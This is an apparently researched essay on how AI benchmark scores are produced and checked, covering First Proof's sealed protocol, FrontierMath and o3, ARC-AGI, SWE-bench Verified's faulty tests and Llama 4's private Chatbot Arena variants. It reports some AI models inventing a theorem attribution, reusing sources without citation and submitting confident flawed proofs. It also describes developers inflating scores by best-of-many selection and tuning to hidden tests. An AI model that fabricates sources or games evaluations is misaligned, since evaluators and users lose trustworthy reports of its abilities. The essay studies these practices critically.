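Adding more AI graders might not have helped, because graders from other companies made the same kind of mistake. Moshkov and colleagues found a similar failure in their practice runs on 30 other problems. The system had unanimously accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another lost one point over a formality. The last got zero because it relied on an invalid step and a counterexample disproved its answer, yet all three versions of Nemotron had given it eight perfect verdicts out of eight.

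This evidence covers one system on six problems, and the graders were AI models, so it can't show how accurately three human medallists marked OpenAI's work in 2025. OpenAI's result was also less vulnerable to this kind of error, because Nemotron's graders made their mistakes on flawed attempts at the hardest problems. OpenAI claimed credit only for five finished proofs and had no solution to the sixth problem.

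Nvidia's run also showed how much one of Tao's rule changes, extra time, could affect a score. The researchers left the system working on problem 6 after the deadline, and it produced a better proof after 8 hours and 25 minutes, nearly twice the permitted time. Independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave the proof 4 points out of 7. That would have raised the total to 33, but Moshkov and colleagues report it separately as unofficial. Someone who saw only the two proofs could not have told which one had taken longer. Nvidia also released the trained models, the code and the submitted proofs, so others with enough chips can rerun the system.

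### Supervising the test as well as the marking

Other school olympiads have tried to close the gap that Dolinar described. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, met in Bolivia a week after the IMO's 2025 dispute, and one of its committee members warned colleagues about the "immense backlash" at the IMO. The minutes, IOI (2025), set out two classes of AI entry. One company competed on site, where staff could check that its system had no internet access, and it could advertise that they had verified that the system had no meaningful human help. Two companies competed remotely on the honour system and had to state that they were unsupervised. All three had to wait a week before publishing, and the organisers had to approve the wording.

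Supervision of this kind takes money and effort. According to the minutes, AI companies were paying the olympiad "substantial" sums, which is awkward for a judge that has to be neutral. A stricter option is for organisers to run the systems themselves, as First Proof later did.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence relied on disclosure for its August 2026 contest between AI models. Its jury marks which entries had a process it could verify, using public information or details that companies share in confidence (IOAI, 2026). IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026) adds that entrants can't withdraw after taking part in a session, which addresses Tao's point about teams that quietly disappear. A model that the public can't use may be ranked but can't win an award. Under that rule, neither model that reached gold level at the 2025 IMO would have been eligible for an award.

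## First Proof's sealed problems and blind referees

The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs, but nobody outside the companies had supervised the tests, and the problems were written for school students. First Proof, which eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, takes its problems from research. It has run three rounds, or "batches", and the organisers redesigned the test after each of the first two. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a blog essay by siliconreckoner, presents the project as the mathematical community's response to years of favourable publicity for olympiad scores.

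### Encrypted answers

On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own work. Most were lemmas, minor theorems that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger result. The authors had proved each one in about five pages or less, and had never posted the proofs online or presented them in a talk. Anyone could try the questions for about a week.

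Entrants in such a contest have to trust that the organisers have the answers and won't change them after seeing the entries. To address this, the organisers encrypted their proofs and posted the file before the contest began. Nobody can read the file without the key, but once the organisers release the key, anyone who saved a copy can unlock it and see what it contained from the start. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the organisers can no longer swap in a different answer.

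The author could still cheat by finding a second key that decrypts the same file into a different proof. This is easy if the key is as long as the message, because for any text of that length, some key will turn the file into it. But modern ciphers use short keys, often of 256 bits, so a file can decrypt to at most 2^256 different texts. A proof of 10,000 characters is about 80,000 bits long, and nearly all of the 2^80,000 strings of that length are gibberish, so the chance that a second key produces a readable proof is effectively zero. Cheating is easier with file formats that tolerate junk, which is one reason cryptographers often publish a hash instead, a short fingerprint for which nobody can find a second matching text.

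The encrypted file protected entrants from the organisers but couldn't show that the answers were new. Two of the ten problems turned out to be contaminated. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a sketch of the proof for problem 1 was in an archived copy of its author's website, and a proof nearly identical to that of problem 9 already existed. When the organisers tried public models, they produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

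### Human help in February

The encryption also did not protect the public from entrants' claims. Participants ran their own tests, and the organisers could not tell how much of a proof came from a person.

The best-known entry came from OpenAI, which ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the proofs were probably correct. A week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim to problem 2 and put the number at five or more.

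OpenAI was candid about its methods, writing that "our process was not as clean as we would like". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They passed on expert feedback, asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs, and set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. The model was also still in training as it solved problems 9 and 10 first and others later in the week, so several versions contributed to the total.

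The February results support only the claim that OpenAI's staff and an unreleased model together produced about five proofs that experts thought were probably right. Nobody outside the company can say how many the model would have produced alone. There was no formal grading, only a public message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

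### The June protocol

Four of the mathematicians set up a non-profit foundation to run the second batch. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a procedure that left the entrants very little to do:

1. From March to May, mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each wrote a statement in advance about the proof's strategy, novelty and difficulty, and promised not to work for AI companies until after September.
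2. Another expert refereed each human proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models, through a service that kept no data. In February, Google and OpenAI had stored the organisers' trial chats for days or weeks.
3. Entrants handed over their code. It could call only publicly available models, and it had to take in all ten problems at once and return its solutions within 24 hours, with no further input.
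4. The organisers started a fresh rented machine on Amazon's cloud for each system, copied in the code and the problems, and collected the solutions and logs at the end.
5. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty experts graded the solutions, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard, with two or three referees for each solution.
6. The editors turned the referees' reports into one verdict per solution. On 10 June they published everything: problems, human and AI solutions, reports, code, logs and costs.

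Because the organisers ran the systems, an entrant couldn't coach a model between attempts, pick a favourite from several runs by hand, or withdraw quietly after a bad result. A harness could still make as many attempts as it liked, but they would appear in the logs and the bill. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". The models still ran on their developers' servers, and entrants supplied the access keys. A company could in theory have recognised the calls and treated them specially, though that would be a much riskier deception than failing to mention a hint in a blog post.

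Referees chose among four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. A referee unsure whether a mathematical gap called for minor or major revisions had to consider whether another expert could so obviously fix it that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct proof always passed, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Built by | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
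| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, no harness | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The referees received 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors on OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil with nothing to submit for problem 6. The editors thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on every other problem. Momus's developers also reported that timeouts had corrupted part of their run. When systems get only one attempt, technical faults like these lower a score that readers will take as a measure of mathematical ability.

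The reports also contain details that a pass count leaves out. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on random differential equations, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed all three referees. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth of MIT, but the paper contains no such theorem. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a paper by the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, closely enough to reuse his labels, and two of them never cited it. They passed anyway because the mathematics was correct.

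### Negative marks in October

For the third batch, First Proof (2026) had reviewers score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof that borrowed ideas without citing them could no longer look as good as one that credited its sources. Only 4 of the 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's.

The other change was to penalise wrong proofs. In June a system lost nothing by submitting a confident proof with a hole in it, and referees had to spend hours finding the hole. In October the correctness score ran from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics with nine authors from the UCLA team, explains that incorrect proofs could score below zero, while blanks and admitted partial results scored exactly zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with probability p of being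 right can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from submitting, which is positive only if p is above one half. A system that can judge its own work should therefore leave its weaker attempts blank.

Five systems entered, and the human proofs were now up to 12 pages long. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, and GPT-6 Astra got seven with one call per problem and no harness. MerLean got four, Anthropic's harness Siege got three, and Humanize got none. Humanize used Kimi K3, the first open-weight model in the contest, and cost about $2,000 to run.

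Siege was the only system to leave many problems blank. It submitted five solutions, and three were correct. But the published result counts only correct answers and ignores the penalty for wrong ones, so Siege got the same 3 as a system with three correct proofs and seven wrong ones would. Leaving problems blank saved the referees work but didn't improve Siege's published result.

The cost of ProofCouncil's run fell from about $3,200 in June to $1,888, and the cost of OpenAI's fell from $117 to $36. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against reading the difference between $36 and $1,888 as the cost of a harness, because ProofCouncil also called other models. A harness doesn't always help, either. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

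First Proof wrote in its press release that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That matches OpenAI's published scores, which rose from five to seven. ProofCouncil's rose from six to nine, which is a gain of two only if the earlier score is raised to include the problem it lost to server errors.

### Which problems and which models

Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate questions for the June batch. The organisers dropped two problems after the preliminary AI tests. A model had immediately reduced one of them to a published result, and for the other a model's search had found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. Dropping them was a sensible response to February's contamination, but this filter removes problems that can be solved by finding a forgotten reference, which is one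 of the most useful things AI does for mathematicians. None of the models in the preliminary tests solved any of the ten problems that remained.

The score of 6 out of 10 is therefore not an estimate of the share of everyday lemmas that AI can prove. If the two dropped problems had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved both, it would have scored 8 out of 12. Other rules made the test easier than research usually is, since every problem had a precise statement and a fairly short proof that somebody had already found.

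A larger drawback of the rule on public models is that it excludes companies' most advanced internal models. Moskowitz reports that companies offered to let First Proof test these and the organisers declined. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the four, said a public service for mathematicians had to test models that mathematicians could use. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) names two systems that the rule excluded in June, Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own AI tests, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see internal models included, to find out where the frontier was.

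First Proof's protocol has therefore never checked a claim like the one that prompted it. OpenAI's February claim was about a model that nobody else could use, and it still depends on OpenAI's own account. The June and October scores are best read as a lower bound on what the leading companies could do at the time.

### Ten problems at a time

In February Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that their ten questions were too few to count as a benchmark. The June batch also had ten questions, and the organisers called it a formal benchmark.

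The earlier judgement was statistically sound. If a system solves 6 of 10 problems drawn at random from a large pool, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the pool runs from about 26% to 88%. For 9 out of 10, it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. October's gap between ProofCouncil and Astra could also be luck. Even if ProofCouncil solved everything Astra did, they differ on only two problems, and when two equally good systems differ on two problems, one of them wins both half the time. The gap between nine and zero is too large to explain by luck.

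More problems would be hard to find. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes across only a few suitable questions a year. The organisers publish every question and answer after the test, so they can't use a question twice.

Other developers can still use the June problems, under much looser conditions. In September the developers of a harness named Ansatz ran it on them, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it passed all ten. One pass was for a partial result, as was ProofCouncil's pass on the same problem. But the solutions had been public for three months, the developers gave Ansatz extra time on two problems, and AI models checked its proofs. One of the paper's experiments shows why the choice of checker matters. When the agents that proposed intermediate results also reviewed them,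 they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

### Referees and money

The referees largely agreed with one another. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists their individual recommendations. On 30 of the 39 June solutions, every referee chose the same one of the four grades. They disagreed about whether a solution should pass only once, on the UCLA harness's answer to problem 7, when two wanted minor revisions and one wanted major ones. The proof passed under the rules because it was correct, though badly written.

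These opinions weren't fully independent, since referees worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. The blinding had limits too. A reviewer of problem 2 complained that a solution had failed to cite "mine", and the missing paper was Schwartz's, so at least one referee had probably contributed a problem. More importantly, the editors who issued the verdicts knew which system had produced each solution. But the referees split over a pass only once, which left the editors little room to favour any system, and readers can compare every verdict with the reports behind it.

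Funding is a harder problem, because First Proof takes donations from companies whose systems it tests. The February round had no funding, but by June the foundation had accepted donations from OpenAI, which had a system in the test, and from Anthropic, which didn't enter until October. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, joined the funders for the third batch. First Proof adopted several safeguards. The companies' donations are unrestricted, so donors can't direct how the foundation spends them. In June the money went towards creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and none of it paid the editors or directors. The foundation also publishes its expenses.

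Blinding provides much of the protection against favouring donors, because referees who don't know which proof is OpenAI's can't easily reward OpenAI for its donation. It doesn't protect against subtler influence, such as a reluctance to change the rules in ways that would drive the large companies away. The organisers turned down these companies' internal models, which is some evidence that they are willing to disappoint donors.

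### What mathematicians and the press concluded

February's results were unclear, and observers interpreted them differently. Scientific American opened its report by saying that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, which was about what the organisers found. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were in shock at how well the systems had done, while Barreto was somewhat disappointed.

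In June the evidence was much better, but the headlines were harsher. *Nature* ran Castelvecchi's story under the headline "Humans outperform AI", and Gulf News published Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Scientific American's headline, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, was almost as harsh, although the article described AI as an emerging, useful and deeply flawed research assistant.

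No humans took the test, but each problem's contributor had to have solved it already, so the human score was automatically ten out of ten. The contributors also had far more than 24 hours. The two mathematicians behind problem 6 estimated four to five months of serious effort. Two AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs of it within a day. Guth spent about two weeks on problem 4, working on it a third of the time, and no AI system came close to solving it. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the problems the AI systems failed to solve were further from anything in the literature, and not necessarily harder.

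Four months later, the Russian technology site SecurityLab reported that AI had "almost caught up with mathematicians". The best score had risen from six to nine out of ten, but the problems and the marking were different. If the underlying success rate had been 75% both times, the average of the two scores, a gap of at least three would still appear about 20% of the time. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the scores alone don't justify going from "humans won" to "almost caught up".

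For Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, a main finding in June was how hard AI proofs are to check. ProofCouncil had spent $951 on problem 4 without solving it, and Abouzaid told Scientific American he feared that mathematicians' grant proposals would one day need large budgets for AI. In October First Proof repeated the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

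## OpenAI's o3 and two private test sets

First Proof publishes its problems after each round and then has to find new ones, whereas the owner of a private test set can reuse its questions for as long as they stay secret. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3's results on two private tests, before it had released the model. OpenAI owned the first, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and ran the test itself. The second, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns it and tested o3 itself.

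### The test that OpenAI owned

The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a math test. Mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a program checks the answers. Candid.Technology quoted Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. The next-best model had scored 2%.

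In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI would receive only the problems from that set. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before launching FrontierMath in November 2024 and got it in time for the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not OpenAI's ownership or access. According to The Decoder, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

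In a reply on the forum LessWrong (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*), Epoch AI added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. But a developer that holds the answers can benefit without training on them, for instance by trying several versions of a model and announcing the best result. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

The disclosure made a high score from a weaker model more likely than readers had assumed, so the 25% was less convincing as evidence, though the disclosure didn't show it was false. The Decoder quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" before testing the model on the held-out set. The economist Paul Romer called the episode "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

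### Why the released model scored 10%

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, according to Candid.Technology. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI published its own result for the model, about 10%, on 18 April. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between this result and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or the 180 problems in the November 2024 version rather than the 290 from February 2025 that Epoch AI used. The model itself may also have changed.

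The choice of problems could matter a lot, because they range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, as Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains. It probably can't explain the whole gap, though. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved. Suppose those 180 problems all stayed in the larger set and the December system could solve none of the 110 new ones. It would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI's 10% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so on these assumptions something else must have changed too. (The bound is rough, since Epoch AI moved ten problems out of the private set to publish them.)

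There is direct evidence for two other changes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the foundation the released o3 was a different model from the December one and did not offer the same level of test-time compute. Nobody has published a run that changes one factor at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best single run it had seen from any model scored 29% on FrontierMath. This is consistent with OpenAI's December 2024 score coming from a very expensive run, but also with that score being inflated.

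The held-out problems offer a way to look for signs that OpenAI's access to the answers inflated o3's score, but the published comparison is for a later model, GPT-5 Pro, on a harder group of problems called Tier 4. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the visible ones, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. Eight problems are too few to settle much, and GPT-5 Pro's result can't rule out that access inflated o3's score. o3's reported 25% remains plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's own run of a version it never released.

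Epoch AI afterwards promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. Developers can pay for the programs that check solutions to its *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI commits to granting access on uniform terms and never exclusively. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish any result. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, so the conflict of interest remains, but readers can now take it into account.

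### ARC-AGI's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public puzzles for training and 400 harder public ones for evaluation, plus a semi-private and a private set of 100 each (sizes from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*). The private set is for a contest in which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them offline. That doesn't work for a commercial model on a company's own servers, because the foundation has to send it the questions. The foundation tests those models on the semi-private set instead, so that the private set would stay secret even if a company kept the questions.

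ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI chose the two settings. Only the first score qualified for ARC Prize's leaderboard, which limits spending to $10,000.

The foundation now estimates that the runs cost $2,680 and $456,000. The December model never had a price, so the foundation multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar model, $80 per million tokens. At launch, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* listed a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles. The foundation's table now lists $66,772 for the same run. That figure is apparently left over from an earlier repricing, since the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the current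 rate. Token counts are safer to compare because cost estimates can change this much.

The foundation also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set. The rules allow this, but the foundation hadn't tested a version without that training, so it is unclear how much of the score came from practice with this kind of puzzle. The foundation's public evaluation puzzles offer a partial check, since a model that had memorised them should do much better on them than on hidden ones. In the cheaper setting, o3 scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles, seven points above its semi-private score. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, a gap this size could be chance.

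In April 2025 the foundation ran the released o3 on the same semi-private set. It scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. The foundation kept that result off its leaderboard because it had so few answers. It also warned that the easier puzzles tended to come back first, which would inflate the score. As with FrontierMath, several things had changed at once. The released model had less computing power, OpenAI had tuned it for chat, and OpenAI said the model hadn't been trained directly on ARC-AGI.

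The score fell steeply on both tests, including the one that a neutral owner had run. The foundation's check established that a version of o3 had solved most of the hidden puzzles, but not that customers would get that version. The foundation could still publish the sample count, token use and training details in December, and then ask OpenAI what had changed, whereas readers of the FrontierMath score were told only that the settings were "aggressive".

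### How a secret set wears out

Whenever an outsider tests a commercial model through the company's interface, the company receives the questions. It may promise not to keep them, but the test's owner can't check. Some owners take precautions. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security", which was possible only because DeepSeek releases the model's weights. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a sealed test of office work, allowed only services that agreed to retain no data.

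A developer can also learn about a hidden test from its scores, without seeing any questions. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a model on a 100-question test, and each version would solve 75% of such questions in the long run. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 points. The best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to announce a score of about 83% for a model that is no better than the other 19. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. But if the developer builds its next model from the winner and repeats the process, it gradually fits its models to the hidden test.

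Esposito and Zhang put both kinds of exposure into a formula for how well a single question separates the best models:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here φ is highest when the question's difficulty θ matches the ability c of the best current models. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaked questions and tuning to a test's format or scoring rule. Keeping the test secret helps keep z low, but c still rises as models improve.

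This distinction matters for a result presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had reached high saturation, meaning that scores could no longer reliably separate the top models. Saturation did not differ significantly between the 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones.

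Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the statistical error of that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the error as if a test with n questions had only √n. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, the error is 10.4 points, R is 0.48 and S is 0.79. If the fifth-best model scored 70%, S would be 0.07.

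Without the square root, the formula would use all 400 questions and give the first example an S of 0.01 instead of 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues found that counting every question barely changes the order of the benchmarks but leaves only 18.3% of them in the same saturation band. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends on using the square root. The comparison between public and private tests should depend on it less, but it includes only eight private tests. If four of those eight were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private tests in general would run from about 16% to 84%, too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm from keeping tests private.

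Even a firm result would reveal little about contamination, because saturation measures whether the top models' scores have bunched together, which happens both when models memorise a test and when they master it. The study does undermine the hope that hiding the questions will by itself keep a benchmark useful for longer. Whether a benchmark counts as saturated also depends heavily on the definition. The study counts ARC-AGI as unsaturated, but in December 2024 the benchmark's makers said the first version was "saturating", partly because a combination of contest entries could solve 81% of the private set. They have since released harder versions, and by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra had scored 99.9% on the third, ARC-AGI-3, in the foundation's own assessment, though with a particularly powerful setup (Fortune (2026)).

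Detecting contamination requires comparing results on exposed and unexposed questions. On two public coding benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data (cited in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Some of that gap could be due to difficulty, since common problems may also be easier.

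### SWE-bench Verified, a public test with faulty checks

SWE-bench Verified shows what can go wrong when everyone can see the questions. Its 500 tasks are real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after human reviewers had removed broken tasks from an earlier version, and scores on it became standard in model announcements.

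OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", since the projects and their fixes are public and models may have trained on them. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for behaviour nobody had asked for.

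Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems have faulty tests. A model that fixed every bug properly but failed these tests, because it couldn't guess their hidden requirements, would score no more than 84%. A model that had memorized the original fixes from its training data could score higher, because it could reproduce the function names the tests require. Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse, since near the top of the scale a model can earn points from memory that it can't earn from skill.

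OpenAI recommended a newer public test, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company audited those tasks, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can exclude the broken tasks and recalculate old scores.

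### Checking questions that readers can't see

FrontierMath's private problems had a higher error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Models had been losing points on questions with wrong answers or faulty statements for the 19 months since the test began. The ranking of models stayed similar, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for all models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

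These errors strengthen an old complaint about private tests. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* asked what the public should conclude if OpenAI's next model scored 60%. The model might have begun to reason like a researcher, or the test might contain many problems that were unexpectedly simple, and only someone who had read the problems could tell which. Readers who can't see a private test also can't show that it is wrong.

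Owners of a private test set can publish sample problems for outsiders to check. Epoch AI has released 12 FrontierMath problems, along with logs of models working on them. If 42% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty and these 12 were chosen at random, the chance that all 12 were sound would be 0.58¹², or about 1 in 700, so careful readers would almost certainly have found an error. But owners choose which problems to publish, and few outsiders will spend days checking one. Epoch AI did correct one of its public problems in January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the misprinted version and been marked wrong.

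An outside audit is stronger. A specialist who has promised confidentiality can check a random sample of the hidden questions and publish the error rate without revealing any of them. With 50 questions and a true error rate of 42%, the estimate would be within about 14 points, which is accurate enough to have revealed a serious problem with FrontierMath. Epoch AI itself conducted the review that did find the errors, so readers have to trust that it was thorough. The encrypted answers that First Proof used wouldn't have helped, because they show only that an owner hasn't changed an answer, not that it is correct.

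Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail: what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the owner looked for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner questions. Companies' internal tests would have to meet the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a coding test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and said nothing about what was in it. Stenstrom and colleagues come closer to Ganhotra's standard. They keep their 128 tasks sealed but publish the scoring procedure, the reference code and made-up example tasks. But they admit that outsiders couldn't reproduce one of their eleven results even in principle, because the hosting company's terms forbid benchmarking and they had to withhold its name.

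## Attempts, cost and added software behind the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra

A score can mislead readers who don't know how the developer got it, even when the questions are sound and the grading is honest. The developer may have tried dozens of versions of the model and published one result, or added software that greatly affects the score. Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 both earned accurate scores that many people misread.

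### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank players in sports and online games. It assumes that each model has a strength s, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

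P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 20 points wins about 53%. Because the method estimates all the models' strengths together, it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a brand, and new prompts every day make it hard to memorise answers. But a developer can still tune a model to voters' preferences, and voting can't establish whether the public will get the same model that voters rated.

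### The wrong Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4, a model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, but that many users assumed it was the released version. The released Maverick gave shorter answers and lacked the ranked model's chatty, emoji-filled style.

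LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers. It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the released version, which did much worse, according to The Decoder.

Voters had preferred the experimental model's answers, so its rank was correct, but it was wrong to apply that rank to a different model. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

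### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more models on the Arena than had appeared on the leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could see their variants' scores and publish only the best one.

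Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They started the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with the figure of 27 still in its abstract.

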